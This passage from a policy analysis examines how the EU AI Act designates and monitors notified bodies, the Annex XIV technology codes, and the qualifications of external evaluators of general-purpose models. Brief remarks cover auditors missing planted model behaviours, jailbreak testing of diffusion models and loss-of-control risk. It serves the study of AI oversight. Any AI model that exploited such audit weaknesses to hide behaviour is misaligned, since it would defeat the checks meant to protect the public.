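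If the laboratory is not accredited, it must give the authority all the documentary evidence needed to verify and keep monitoring its compliance with Article 31. The authority's staff, or the accreditation body if the member state has delegated the work, then examine that evidence. Article 28 requires the authority to have enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, but it does not require expertise in speech. An official with a general AI background could check that the test procedures exist and look orderly, but might not notice that the laboratory has tested only clear recordings of native speakers. A different official must make the final decision, and depends on what the first one noticed and wrote down.

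### What each accreditation standard checks

An accreditation certificate states which standard the organisation meets and for which activity. Four standards matter most for AI.

| Standard | Who it is for | What the accreditors check | Use and limits for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Whether the body sets competence criteria for each task, authorises and monitors its staff, and has someone other than the evaluator review the result | Can cover both the AI system and the developer's organisation |
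| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Whether auditors can judge an organisation's policies and procedures, and return regularly to check them | Can establish that a developer has a testing procedure, but not that its system works |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether inspectors can examine an item and use professional judgement to decide if it meets the requirements | Can cover the AI system, but not the developer's quality management |
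| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Whether the laboratory validates its methods, estimates uncertainty and compares its results with those of other laboratories | Suits measurements such as error rates for different accents, but not the decision to certify |

A body that certifies products under ISO/IEC 17065 must also meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025 if it does its own testing, and of ISO/IEC 17021-1 if it audits management systems as part of its evaluation.

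Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor any member state has set a standard for bodies that follow the AI Act's own assessment procedure. European Accreditation recommends ISO/IEC 17065 as the "preferred standard", but this is not legally binding. It chose this standard because the procedure combines an audit of the developer's quality management with an examination of the system's technical documentation, and the examination is a product certification task.

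A notified body must also carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the developer's tests. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters. The voice laboratory would therefore need someone who can analyse a speech model's parameters, even if most of its assessments never require it.

AI in regulated products follows the procedures in product law, which sometimes lead to a different standard. Under Module H, one of these procedures, the notified body approves the manufacturer's full quality-assurance system. For several kinds of product, including some boats and radio equipment, the preferred standard for Module H is ISO/IEC 17021-1. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under this standard does not by itself show that a body is competent to assess technical systems. European Accreditation therefore also requires auditors to know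 the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

ISO/IEC 17020 is the preferred standard for three other procedures, which concern pressure equipment, boats and lifts. Inspection bodies are not competent to assess quality management, but Jacobs and colleagues find that this leaves no gap in practice. Two of the procedures do not require an outside body, and the lift inspection has to be combined with a procedure for which ISO/IEC 17065 is preferred.

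Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the requirements for assessment bodies are well suited to AI, though they acknowledge that the accreditors chose these standards without AI components in mind. Their conclusion seems generous about technology-specific skill. An auditor of radio equipment might meet the extra requirement for such skill by knowing about transmitters and antennas, without ever having tested a neural network. Even ISO/IEC 17065 lets the body set its own competence criteria, so much depends on whether the accreditors can tell when those criteria are too low.

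The technical criteria are not settled either. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a standards document, lists data quality, metrics and what terms mean in practice among the challenges.

Jacobs and colleagues are more critical of the assessment procedures. Under the original Act, some procedures in product law let a body examine an AI component without auditing the developer's quality management. They warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would create the opposite problem by letting a body audit the developer without examining the AI system. The final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires both the audit and the examination. A body approved under product law therefore needs people who can audit an organisation and people who can test a model and its data.

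### Notification and objections

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the notification details the body's activities, its assessment modules and the types of AI system concerned, and includes the attestation of its competence. Since the 2026 amendments, the authority must also base the notification on the EU's list of codes for AI systems.

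The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the laboratory may start work as a notified body. If anyone does, the Commission consults the member state and the laboratory and decides whether the approval is justified.

The shorter period makes sense if the accreditors did their work well, but it leaves little time to check. In two weeks, a reviewer in another country could notice that the file includes no speech specialist, but would hardly have time to discover that a listed specialist lacks the necessary skill. The accreditation body's assessors are probably the last people to look closely at an accredited laboratory's competence before it issues certificates.

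### Subcontracting

The laboratory has no phonetician, so it might hire a university group to record test calls in different accents. Under Article 33 of the Act, the laboratory must make sure the group meets the requirements of Article 31 and tell the notifying authority about the subcontracting. The developer of the system under assessment must agree to it, and the laboratory remains fully responsible for the work. The laboratory must also keep its assessment of the group's qualifications available to the authority for five years after the contract ends.

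The laboratory, not the authority, therefore judges the phoneticians first. It must also check their independence, which could rule out a group that develops voice-identification systems.

Article 31 requires a body to have enough competence of its own to evaluate the work outsiders do for it, so it cannot outsource all its expertise. A firm of lawyers and project managers could not rely entirely on hired speech engineers, because none of its own staff could judge the tests. It is unclear how much expertise is enough. Reviewing a set of recordings takes less skill than making one, but the reviewer still has to notice which accents are missing. *Notified bodies*, by the Italian accreditation body Accredia, reports that the revised European guidance for accrediting notified bodies has a new chapter on subcontracting.

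### Monitoring, restriction and withdrawal

Once approved, the laboratory must update its file whenever something relevant changes. If one of its two speech engineers resigns, it should probably tell the authority, although the Act does not list which changes are relevant. Article 30 requires arrangements for regular monitoring when an approval is based on documents, but sets no frequency.

If the laboratory later wants to assess face recognition as well, it has to repeat the application and notification procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 36* applies them to every extension of scope.

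An authority with sufficient reason to think that the laboratory no longer meets the requirements must investigate without delay and hear the laboratory's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. For example, if the laboratory lost its expertise in voice systems, the authority could restrict the designation so that the laboratory stopped assessing those systems but continued with fingerprints.

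The laboratory has ten days to inform its customers of such a decision. The authority has three months to report to the Commission and the other member states on how the decision affects existing certificates. The authority must also make the laboratory suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

When an authority withdraws a body's designation, certificates that the body issued properly remain valid for nine months only if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. The new body must complete its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. If no other body can assess voice systems, these conditions cannot be met, and developers who did nothing wrong could lose their certificates. An authority might therefore hesitate to withdraw the designation of the only specialist in a field.

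The Commission can also investigate doubts about a notified body's competence. If the body is found not to meet the requirements and the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

### The route for bodies already approved under product law

Many potential applicants already assess medical devices, toys or other regulated products. Under the 2026 amendments, they can seek approval under both the AI Act and product law through a single application and assessment. A body approved under several product laws needs to apply for AI Act designation only once, and the designation then applies under all of them.

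Unless the member state chooses otherwise, the authority that approves bodies under the product law also handles the combined application. Its officials may be experts in products such as pacemakers but know little about machine learning. They must cooperate with the authority appointed under the AI Act, but the amendments do not specify which of the two examines the applicant's AI expertise.

The single application is also available only where the product law provides for one. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification organisation whose Dutch company is a notified body for medical devices, pointed out in comments on the Commission's proposal that the Medical Devices Regulation does not. The final law has the same condition, so medical-device bodies will have to apply separately unless the EU changes that regulation. They can reuse documents from their existing approval to speed up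 the procedure.

Bodies approved under product law may also assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided their existing approval included an assessment of their independence, integrity and competence against the relevant paragraphs of Article 31. Those paragraphs include the one on having staff who know the relevant types of AI system. The bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

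That date falls between the two dates on which the high-risk requirements begin to apply. The requirements for biometric systems and other high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, eight weeks before it, but the interim power does not cover stand-alone biometric systems. Our laboratory therefore needs a full designation first. For it to start work on 2 December, its authority would have to send the notification by 18 November if the laboratory is accredited, or by 2 October if it is not. In practice, it would need the designation months earlier, because developers need finished certificates by the time the rules apply. The need is less urgent for systems already on the market because, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, further units of the same type and model need no certificate as long as the design stays the same.

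The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, 187 days after the application deadline. According to Recital 18, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it would expire about six months before any product had to meet the requirements, and would help only manufacturers who want an early assessment.

The binding text is less clear, because Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but does not expressly end the power on that day. Suppose a medical-device body applies in the last week of January 2028 and is still waiting for a decision in August. It could argue that it may continue to assess AI because it applied on time. An authority could reply that recital 18 limits the power to 18 months. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

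If the authority's reading is right, it has just over six months to process the last applications, and the objection period can take two of those months. After that, manufacturers would still need their products assessed. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might start in early 2027. It warned that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

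The amendments moved machinery out of the group of products to which most of the AI Act applies directly, so a body approved only for machinery does not receive the interim power. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### BSI's objection and the case for speed

BSI objects that existing approvals are no evidence of competence in AI. An authority that approved a body for medical devices checked whether its staff could assess medical devices, and could not have checked them against the AI Act because it did not yet exist. BSI accepts that earlier reviews of independence, impartiality and integrity are still useful, since product law has similar requirements. But the AI Act adds work on datasets, bias, logs and human oversight that those reviews did not fully cover.

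If authorities apply the condition strictly, a body approved before the AI Act will usually lack the interim power, because nobody assessed its staff's knowledge of AI. It would first need an additional assessment under product law. If authorities accept the old approval as sufficient, they will let bodies assess AI even though nobody has examined those bodies' competence in the subject. The strict reading fits the wording better, since the law requires evidence from the existing notification, but it would make the interim power much less useful.

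BSI proposes that authorities treat AI Act designation as an extension of a body's existing scope, accepting what they have already checked and examining only the new competences, including the technology codes and the ability to assess training data. It also opposes a fixed deadline, arguing that bodies need time to build AI expertise and that rushed applications could lower the quality of assessments.

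BSI would benefit from a shorter procedure, but its proposal would focus the authority's effort where the evidence is weakest. The final law partly does this by allowing bodies to reuse documents. Calling the designation an extension would not remove the formal steps, though, because extending even an existing AI Act designation requires a new application and notification.

The legislators had reason to hurry, since manufacturers could be unable to sell safe products if too few bodies were approved in time to assess them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and delays in setting up national assessment frameworks (Recital 2). It adds that the single application should avoid duplication and speed up designation "while maintaining the same level of scrutiny" (Recital 17).

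That is a good reason not to check a body's independence twice, but a weaker reason to skip the first check of its AI expertise, because a certificate from an assessor who cannot test the system gives buyers little protection.

### Whether documents can show technology-specific skill

Documents can reveal that a body lacks competence. If an applicant claims to assess voice systems but employs nobody who has worked with speech, the authority can reject the claim without testing anyone. CVs, procedures and past reports can also show that a body has relevant experience and works methodically.

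The documents in an application are much less useful for telling a good speech specialist from a mediocre one. In the AuditBench experiments, an automated auditor sometimes had a tool that displayed the right clue and still missed the planted behaviour. An assessment body with the same problem could truthfully list the tool in its application. Past reports have a similar weakness, because a report of no problems could result from a sound system or a careless test.

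Watching the laboratory at work is better, provided the assessor understands speech models. Even then, the assessor can judge the laboratory's method but not whether it found every flaw, because nobody knows how many flaws the system has.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, testing laboratories monitor their performance by comparing their results with other laboratories' results, for example in proficiency tests, where several laboratories measure the same item. A notifying authority could adapt this method by giving applicants voice systems with planted flaws, such as a higher error rate for one accent, mixed with systems without those flaws to check for false alarms.

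Such a test would need to be fairly large. If an applicant finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, its true success rate on similar flaws could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. Finding 40 of 50 would narrow the range to 66–90%. Building 50 flawed systems for every technology would be expensive, and the set would no longer measure skill once applicants learned the answers. Authorities could share the cost, but they would also need new flaws regularly, including some unlike those in earlier rounds.

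Articles 28 to 31 do not require a test of this kind, but they allow one. The authorities design their own assessment procedures and could request a proficiency test result as part of the evidence. Without practical tests, a designation for voice systems would show that a body has orderly procedures and staff who appear qualified, but the authority would have little basis for judging how often the body detects a voice system's faults.

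## The EU list of technology codes and where general-purpose AI falls in it

Since 27 July 2026, Annex XIV of the AI Act has required applicants seeking to become notified bodies to use a fixed list of codes when they describe the scope they want. A voice laboratory that plans to assess conventional speech models would include AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0202, for systems that process signal and audio data. The European Commission designed the codes for NANDO, its public database of notified bodies, where developers can look up who may assess their systems.

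### Product, biometric and technology codes

Annex XIV, as published on EUR-Lex, contains 22 codes in three families. Eleven AIP codes cover AI in regulated products, one for each product law. For example, AIP 0102 covers toys, AIP 0104 covers lifts and AIP 0111 covers medical devices. The numbering starts at 0102 because the legislators removed the first item, machinery, from this part of the Act. Three AIB codes cover biometric systems: AIB 0201 for remote identification, AIB 0202 for sorting people into categories, and AIB 0203 for recognising emotions.

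The eight AIH codes describe the technology.

| Code | Category | AI systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI and expert systems | Systems based on symbolic AI (explicit rules and facts), expert knowledge, or search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning, excluding generative AI and general-purpose AI systems | Systems that process structured data, such as tables |
| AIH 0202 | Same | Systems that process signal and audio data |
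| AIH 0203 | Same | Systems that process text |
| AIH 0204 | Same | Systems that process images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Same | Systems that learn from their environment, unless AIH 0401 covers them |
| AIH 0301 | Systems based on general-purpose AI models or generative AI | Generative AI systems, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging AI technologies | Systems based on emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI |

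Recital 43, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls the AIP and AIB codes "vertical" and the AIH codes "horizontal". A horizontal code works together with a vertical one. To assess a conventional neural network that finds fractures in X-rays, a body would need AIP 0111 for the medical device and AIH 0204 for the images. The number of possible pairs is

(11 + 3) × 8 = 112

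although some, such as lifts with generative AI, may rarely occur.

The annex doesn't make clear whether an authority approves codes in pairs or individually. Suppose a body can assess medical devices that analyse images and toys that process text. If the authority approves pairs, the body may assess only those two combinations. If it approves the four codes separately, the body may also assess toys that analyse images and medical devices that process text. Separate approval seems closer to the amended Article 28 (in the Future of Life Institute's edition), under which one designation covers all of a body's product laws. Separate approval is simpler, but it assumes that skill with a technology carries over from one product to another.

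The list makes few distinctions by architecture. It separates symbolic AI from machine learning, but has no codes for transformers, recurrent models or mixtures of experts. It distinguishes between data types only for conventional machine learning, where a body that wants to assess both speech and image systems needs two codes. For generative systems, AIH 0301 covers speech, images, text, robot actions and protein sequences.

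### How generative AI ended up with one code

The Commission's November 2025 proposal had ten technology codes, two of them for generative AI. One covered single-modality systems, and the other covered multimodal systems and those based on general-purpose models. In March 2026, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) merged these two codes into AIH 0301.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an explanatory note from the Council's presidency, says the changes were meant to make the list's structure clearer and simpler. The presidency also cut the biometric codes from nine to three and maintained that the changes left the list's scope, main categories and general logic intact. This is fair for the biometric codes, because the nine codes had divided the same three kinds of system by whether the user was an EU institution, a police or migration authority,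 or anyone else. An auditor needs much the same technical skill whoever the user is.

Merging the generative codes removed the technical distinction between single-modality and multimodal generators, which was not very useful. A body that had tested only text generators could have received the single-modality code and used it to assess a voice generator. The proposed codes would have shown which bodies could handle several modalities at once, but not which modalities each body knew.

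The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, explains that technical experts helped develop the codes. The experts considered the equipment and categories of professional skill needed for an assessment. Symbolic AI needs only ordinary servers, whereas general-purpose AI needs large clusters of graphics processors.

The Commission's two criteria, equipment and skills, would produce different lists, and the final single code for generative AI fits the equipment better than the skills. A body with enough processors can run a speech model as well as a text model, but a tester who writes good text prompts may not notice that a synthetic accent sounds wrong.

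### An emotion-recognition system without an audio code

Suppose a company sells software that analyses customers' voices and faces during video calls to estimate whether they are angry, confused or satisfied. (The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, but this software analyses only customers.) The first version contains two conventional classifiers, one for voices and one for faces. A body assessing it would need the codes AIB 0203 for emotion recognition, AIH 0202 for audio and AIH 0204 for video.

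In the second version, the company replaces both classifiers with a general-purpose model that takes sound and video as input. The software does the same job with the same recordings, but the required codes now appear to be only AIB 0203 and AIH 0301. A body could have earned AIB 0203 by assessing systems that analyse facial expressions and AIH 0301 by assessing chatbots, so it could hold every required code without ever having tested a system that processes speech.

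The wording mostly supports this reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIV*, the heading above the data-type codes excludes "generative AI and general-purpose AI systems", and AIH 0301 expressly includes systems based on general-purpose models. The drafting history also supports it, because the Council's March text excluded "GPAI" from the data-type codes without distinguishing models from systems.

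However, a lawyer could argue that the audio and image codes also apply. Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. The emotion software has only one purpose. It also produces labels rather than new text, sound or images, so it may not be generative in the ordinary sense. If it is neither general-purpose nor generative, the heading does not exclude it, and the body would also need AIH 0202 and AIH 0204.

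This argument goes against the wording of AIH 0301, which seems to treat every system based on a general-purpose model as a kind of generative AI. It is probably the weaker reading, but authorities in two countries could reasonably disagree. When the Commission proposed the codes, it announced guidelines on the competences and designation of assessment bodies, which would be a good place to settle the question.

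The answer may also depend on how the company describes its model. If the new model is a specialised speech and video model that is too narrow to count as general-purpose and generates no content, the data-type codes apply. If it is slightly broader, AIH 0301 applies instead. Either way, the test recordings and most of the skills needed to judge the results would be the same.

The staffing requirements in Article 31 provide some protection, because a careful authority could use them to refuse AIH 0301 to an applicant with expertise only in text. But the authority would have to do this on its own initiative, and developers could not tell from the code whether it had, since the database would list a body with no speech engineers under the same code as one with excellent speech engineers.

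The gap is probably smaller for regulated products. A general-purpose model that drafts reports from X-rays would need AIP 0111 and AIH 0301, but not the image code. However, a body that already assesses imaging devices should employ people who understand X-rays, because medical-device law requires relevant product expertise. The AIB codes are not backed by an older product law, so a biometric assessor may have no such experience.

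### Agents

Agents are even harder to classify under the list. An agent might read a patient's glucose measurements, use a language model to interpret them and adjust an insulin pump. Such an agent is based on a general-purpose model, so AIH 0301 covers it. It is also agentic AI, which AIH 0401 explicitly mentions, but that code is for technologies "not covered by other codes".

An authority could require AIH 0301 alone because that code already covers the agent, AIH 0401 alone because that code specifically mentions the agent, or both. Requiring both would best match the skills involved, because the assessor has to understand the language model and also test what happens when it uses tools over many steps. However, the annex doesn't clearly require both codes.

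In the Commission's proposal, AIH 0401 read only "Agentic AI", with no condition about other codes. During the negotiations, the presidency wanted a more open category, so it renamed it "Emerging AI technologies" and limited the code to technologies that had no code of their own. It kept agents as an example, even though most current agents run on models that AIH 0301 covers.

In comments to the Council in February 2026, Austria asked for the category to be deleted, arguing that agentic AI can combine several technologies but is not a technology itself. Austria preferred three broad groups: symbolic approaches, "subsymbolic" ones such as machine learning, and combinations or other approaches. These groups would have been more consistent but would have given even less information about an assessor's skills. An agent needs extra tests whether or not it counts as a separate technology, and a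 code used alongside the others could have covered those tests.

### The case for finer and coarser codes

The main argument for finer codes is that they make an authority ask about a specific skill. An applicant for an audio code has to show competence in audio, while an applicant for AIH 0301 can choose its strongest examples. Finer codes would therefore suit recital 43's aim of full competence. BSI calls the annex a list of "competency codes", but that name overstates what AIH 0301 covers, since the code identifies a large group of systems and no particular competence.

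The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) wanted the technology codes removed. It objected that the definitions were unclear, the boundaries ambiguous and the administrative burden too high. It cited AIH 0201, for structured data, and AIH 0205, for systems that learn from their environment, as examples. BDI also considered it premature to introduce codes before the harmonised standards for AI were ready.

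BDI represents manufacturers, which would pay for the assessments, but it has a point about the boundaries. Software may convert a heart monitor's electrical signal into a table of heart rates before a model analyses it, so the data could count as a signal under AIH 0202 or as structured data under AIH 0201. A call-centre system that transcribes speech and then classifies the transcript might need an audio code, a text code or both. Every additional code creates more borderline cases like these.

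Another reason for caution is that many general-purpose models accept text, images and sound together. If each modality had its own code, a body would need several approvals to assess one product and still might not know how to test the combinations. Omni-SafetyBench showed that some models that handled each kind of input fairly safely failed much more often when the inputs were combined. Finer codes therefore need to cover combinations as well as individual modalities.

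In a related objection, France wanted to drop the AIP codes for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics as duplicates, because bodies in those fields already hold codes that show their competence. The final list keeps both AIP codes. France's argument was reasonable for competence in assessing the products themselves, but an existing medical-device code does not show that a body can assess the AI inside the device.

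The argument about supply is harder to judge. Suppose ten bodies hold AIH 0301, but only three can test speech properly. If a separate speech code replaced the general one for voice products, developers of those products could choose from three assessors instead of ten, and would probably wait longer and pay more. But under the general code, the other seven bodies can certify voice products without being able to test speech properly.

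A finer code mainly burdens bodies that could do the work but struggle to prove it, or that could hire the right subcontractors and judge their results. An authority can reduce this burden, but not remove it, by accepting subcontracted expertise and making it easy to add a code later. Team-NB, the association of medical-device bodies, expects bottlenecks before the August 2028 deadline even if countries apply the codes pragmatically.

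On balance, finer codes are worthwhile when assessors need different skills on either side of the boundary and an authority can tell from the product which side it falls on. Speech and images meet both conditions fairly well. Architecture often fails the second because developers may not disclose it. It may also fall short on the first, since the skills for many designs may be quick to learn.

### What the medical-device codes suggest

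Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185 had already introduced roughly 70 codes of this kind for medical devices, and a separate set for in vitro diagnostics. The central idea of Recital 43, a "multi-dimensional typology", comes from that regulation, as does the aim of full competence.

The medical codes are much more detailed than the AI codes. One group describes what a device is and what it is for, while others describe special characteristics and manufacturing technologies. A body that assesses a pacemaker may need a code for implants that stimulate the body, and others for sterile devices, software and electronic components. The codes deliberately overlap because a sterilisation expert and a software engineer check different parts of the same pacemaker. AIH 0301, by contrast, replaces the audio and image codes instead of adding to them.

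A code also provides more evidence about the staff behind it under medical-device law, because the law ties it to their experience. Annex VII of the Medical Devices Regulation requires staff who review products to have a relevant degree and, as a rule, four years of professional experience in health care products or related work. They must have spent two of those years on the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology under assessment, or on related science. The AI Act has no such minimum, so the meaning of an AIH code depends largely on what each authority chooses to require.

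The Medical Devices Regulation also lets an authority narrow a broad code by attaching conditions to a designation, and the authority must include these conditions in its notification. The AI Act's notification rules do not mention such conditions. If authorities could add "text and images only" to AIH 0301, they could deal with much of the emotion-recognition problem without new codes.

The medical device codes were detailed but still needed explanation. In December 2019, two years after the regulation, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, published a note on how to use them. The AI codes will probably need similar guidance, especially on systems that seem to fit several codes. The medical device codes also show how categories become outdated, since the 2017 list has a code for software but none that separates AI from other software.

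The medical precedent also suggests that too few bodies may be designated. About 20 were designated when the Medical Devices Regulation began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the earlier rules. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because the bodies lacked capacity. But the regulation had also introduced stricter requirements and a long approval procedure involving experts from several countries, so the shortage cannot be attributed to the codes alone. It is unclear how many more bodies would have been designated with a simpler list.

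### How the list could change

Under Article 30, the Commission can amend Annex XIV without a new law. It may add or withdraw codes, categories and types of system, or move a code from one category to another. It has to base the change on technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence. The tests in which models behaved differently with speech, images and text seem to qualify.

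The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends less essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If either objects, the change does not take effect. They can also revoke the Commission's power.

The smallest useful change would be to apply the existing data-type codes to generative and general-purpose systems as well. The Commission could withdraw the category that excludes these systems and put its codes in a new category without the exclusion, which would keep the list at eight technology codes. A body would then need AIB 0203, AIH 0301, AIH 0202 and AIH 0204 for the emotion software, whichever reading of the current heading is correct.

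Under this solution, a body might earn the audio code by testing conventional classifiers and AIH 0301 by testing chatbots, without having any experience with a general-purpose model that processes sound. Subdividing AIH 0301 would show more clearly whether a body has that experience. The following codes are one possible division, not an official proposal.

| Possible code for generative and general-purpose AI | Example of a system | Evidence an applicant might provide |
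|---|---|---|
| Text | Medical device that summarises a patient's symptoms | Tests in the languages in which the product will be sold |
| Images and video | System that drafts reports from scans | Tests with altered pictures and timed events |
| Speech and other audio | Talking toy | Tests across ages, accents and background noise |
| Physical actions | Device that a general-purpose model moves | Trials in simulation and on the device |
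| Biological data | In vitro diagnostic based on a genetic sequence model | Checks by biologists and, where appropriate, a laboratory |
| Combined modalities | Emotion software that uses voice and video | Tests in which harmless parts become harmful together |

These six codes would replace one, for a total of 13 technology codes and at most 182 pairs. The emotion software would need AIB 0203 and three technology codes: images and video, speech, and combined modalities. A body with expertise only in text and images could no longer assess it without adding expertise in speech.

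Six codes may be too many for a small market. The Commission could begin with separate codes for speech and physical actions, where the evidence of different behaviour is strong, and leave the rest under AIH 0301. It could also make agentic AI an additional code that applies alongside the underlying model's code. Architecture would be better considered when staffing each assessment, since a new code for every design could be out of date before any assessment body received it.

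It would be easier to divide AIH 0301 before many bodies hold it, because Article 30 has no rule for bodies that already hold a code when the Commission withdraws it. Requiring them to apply again could interrupt their work, but if they received all the new codes automatically, those codes would not be evidence of their skills. The Commission could give existing bodies a transition period to provide the missing evidence, if its delegated power allows that.

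If Parliament or the Council used the full six months to consider a change to the list, the Commission would have to send it to them by early June 2027 for it to take effect before the biometric requirements apply in December. If the change came that late, most biometric assessors would still apply under the old list.

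## Who is qualified to evaluate the model itself

The technology codes apply to bodies that assess AI systems, so evaluators don't need one to test a general-purpose model. Outsiders have two official routes to evaluating the model itself. The developer can hire an external evaluator under the EU's Code of Practice, or the Commission can appoint an expert under Article 92 of the AI Act. A third route, in Article 75(1e), covers certain high-risk systems rather than the model, mostly systems that a developer has built on its own model.

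| Route | Who chooses the assessor | Qualifications that count | Architecture or modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The developer | Expertise in the risk under test, and experience in evaluating models | Not among the criteria |
| Article 92 | The Commission | Expertise in AI, independence from providers, and any criteria in the call for applicants | Not among the criteria, but the Commission could add them to a call |
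| Article 75(1e) | The Commission, from among notified bodies | Designation under the AI Act | One technology code covers generative and general-purpose systems, whatever data they handle |

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These developers agree to test the model for these risks themselves and to have independent external evaluators test it too.

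Appendix 3.4 covers every team that carries out these evaluations, inside or outside the company. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists three "indicative" qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published method for evaluating models for that risk, which other researchers have peer-reviewed or many people use;
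- three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

Appendix 3.5 sets three further conditions for external evaluators. They need significant expertise in the risk, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have appropriate information security, internally and in their dealings with others. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it.

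These conditions leave a lot to judgement. A chemist's PhD on nerve agents is relevant, but the chemist may never have tested a language model, so the team also needs someone who has. The Code does not define how much expertise is "significant", and no authority approves the evaluator in advance. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in its report to the AI Office. The developer may also rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

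Architecture and modality do appear elsewhere in the chapter. Developers must treat a model's ability to process several modalities or to control physical systems as a possible source of risk. Architecture matters when a developer wants to skip the external evaluation because the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this exception, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference, including in architecture, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

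A developer that replaced a dense transformer with a looped one might therefore lose the exception, for instance if the new model's written reasoning were harder to monitor. The developer would then need an external evaluator, but the evaluator would not have to know anything about looped models.

The Code's standards for evaluation work partly make up for this. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and test it in conditions similar to its expected use. An evaluator who tried only transformer jailbreaks on a diffusion language model would probably fall short, since researchers have published much more effective attacks for that design. A test for harmful manipulation should include speech if the model will make phone calls. A team of experts on persuasion could meet the qualification criteria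 and still test speech badly, and the developer might not notice.

### When a developer finds no qualified evaluator

A developer may skip external evaluation if it fails to appoint an adequately qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any evaluators it has identified. One example of such a search in the Code is a public call open for 20 business days.

The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty, so the developer can still release the model if it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

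Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A 20-day call for applicants followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight weeks, plus the time needed to compare applicants, sign a contract and arrange access. A developer that opened its call six weeks before release could hardly complete both steps, and the AI Office might reasonably ask whether the search began early enough.

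The developer also writes the call for evaluators. If it requires an unusual combination of skills, offers little money or sets restrictive terms, qualified evaluators may not apply. Small companies can also ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### Objections during the drafting

According to The Decoder, the first draft of the Code already called for sufficient independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties.

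*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in favour of fewer obligations on developers, argued that external assessment should be optional. It noted that recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing. It also argued that few experts could assess systemic risks at the level of the model, and that nobody had yet developed well-supported criteria for judging whether external tests were valid. The paper proposed encouraging external assessment only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

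The final Code contains something close to the first and third conditions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe or if no suitable evaluator is available, but not because it has enough experts of its own. That last restriction seems right, because even an excellent internal team is not independent.

The paper also objected to fixed qualifications. It argued that requiring a PhD, for example, favours one kind of assessor without evidence that such people do better work, and that in large companies researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run. This criticism has some force, since none of the experiments with planted flaws tested whether credentials predict an auditor's success. The final text reduces the problem by making the qualifications indicative and accepting equivalent experience.

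Other organisations wanted outside testing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, welcomed the requirement because it considered independent assessment crucial for bringing in a broad enough range of expertise. In *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, the Future of Life Institute said it was seeking mandatory testing by qualified and independent third parties.

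### The AI Office's workshop on qualifications

Almost a year after the Code appeared, the AI Office was still working out what "adequately qualified" should mean. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, tentatively planned for 15 July. Applicants needed experience in high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, a record of leading work on AI governance, or both. Examples of relevant experience included red teaming, studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, and evaluations that examine a model's internals.

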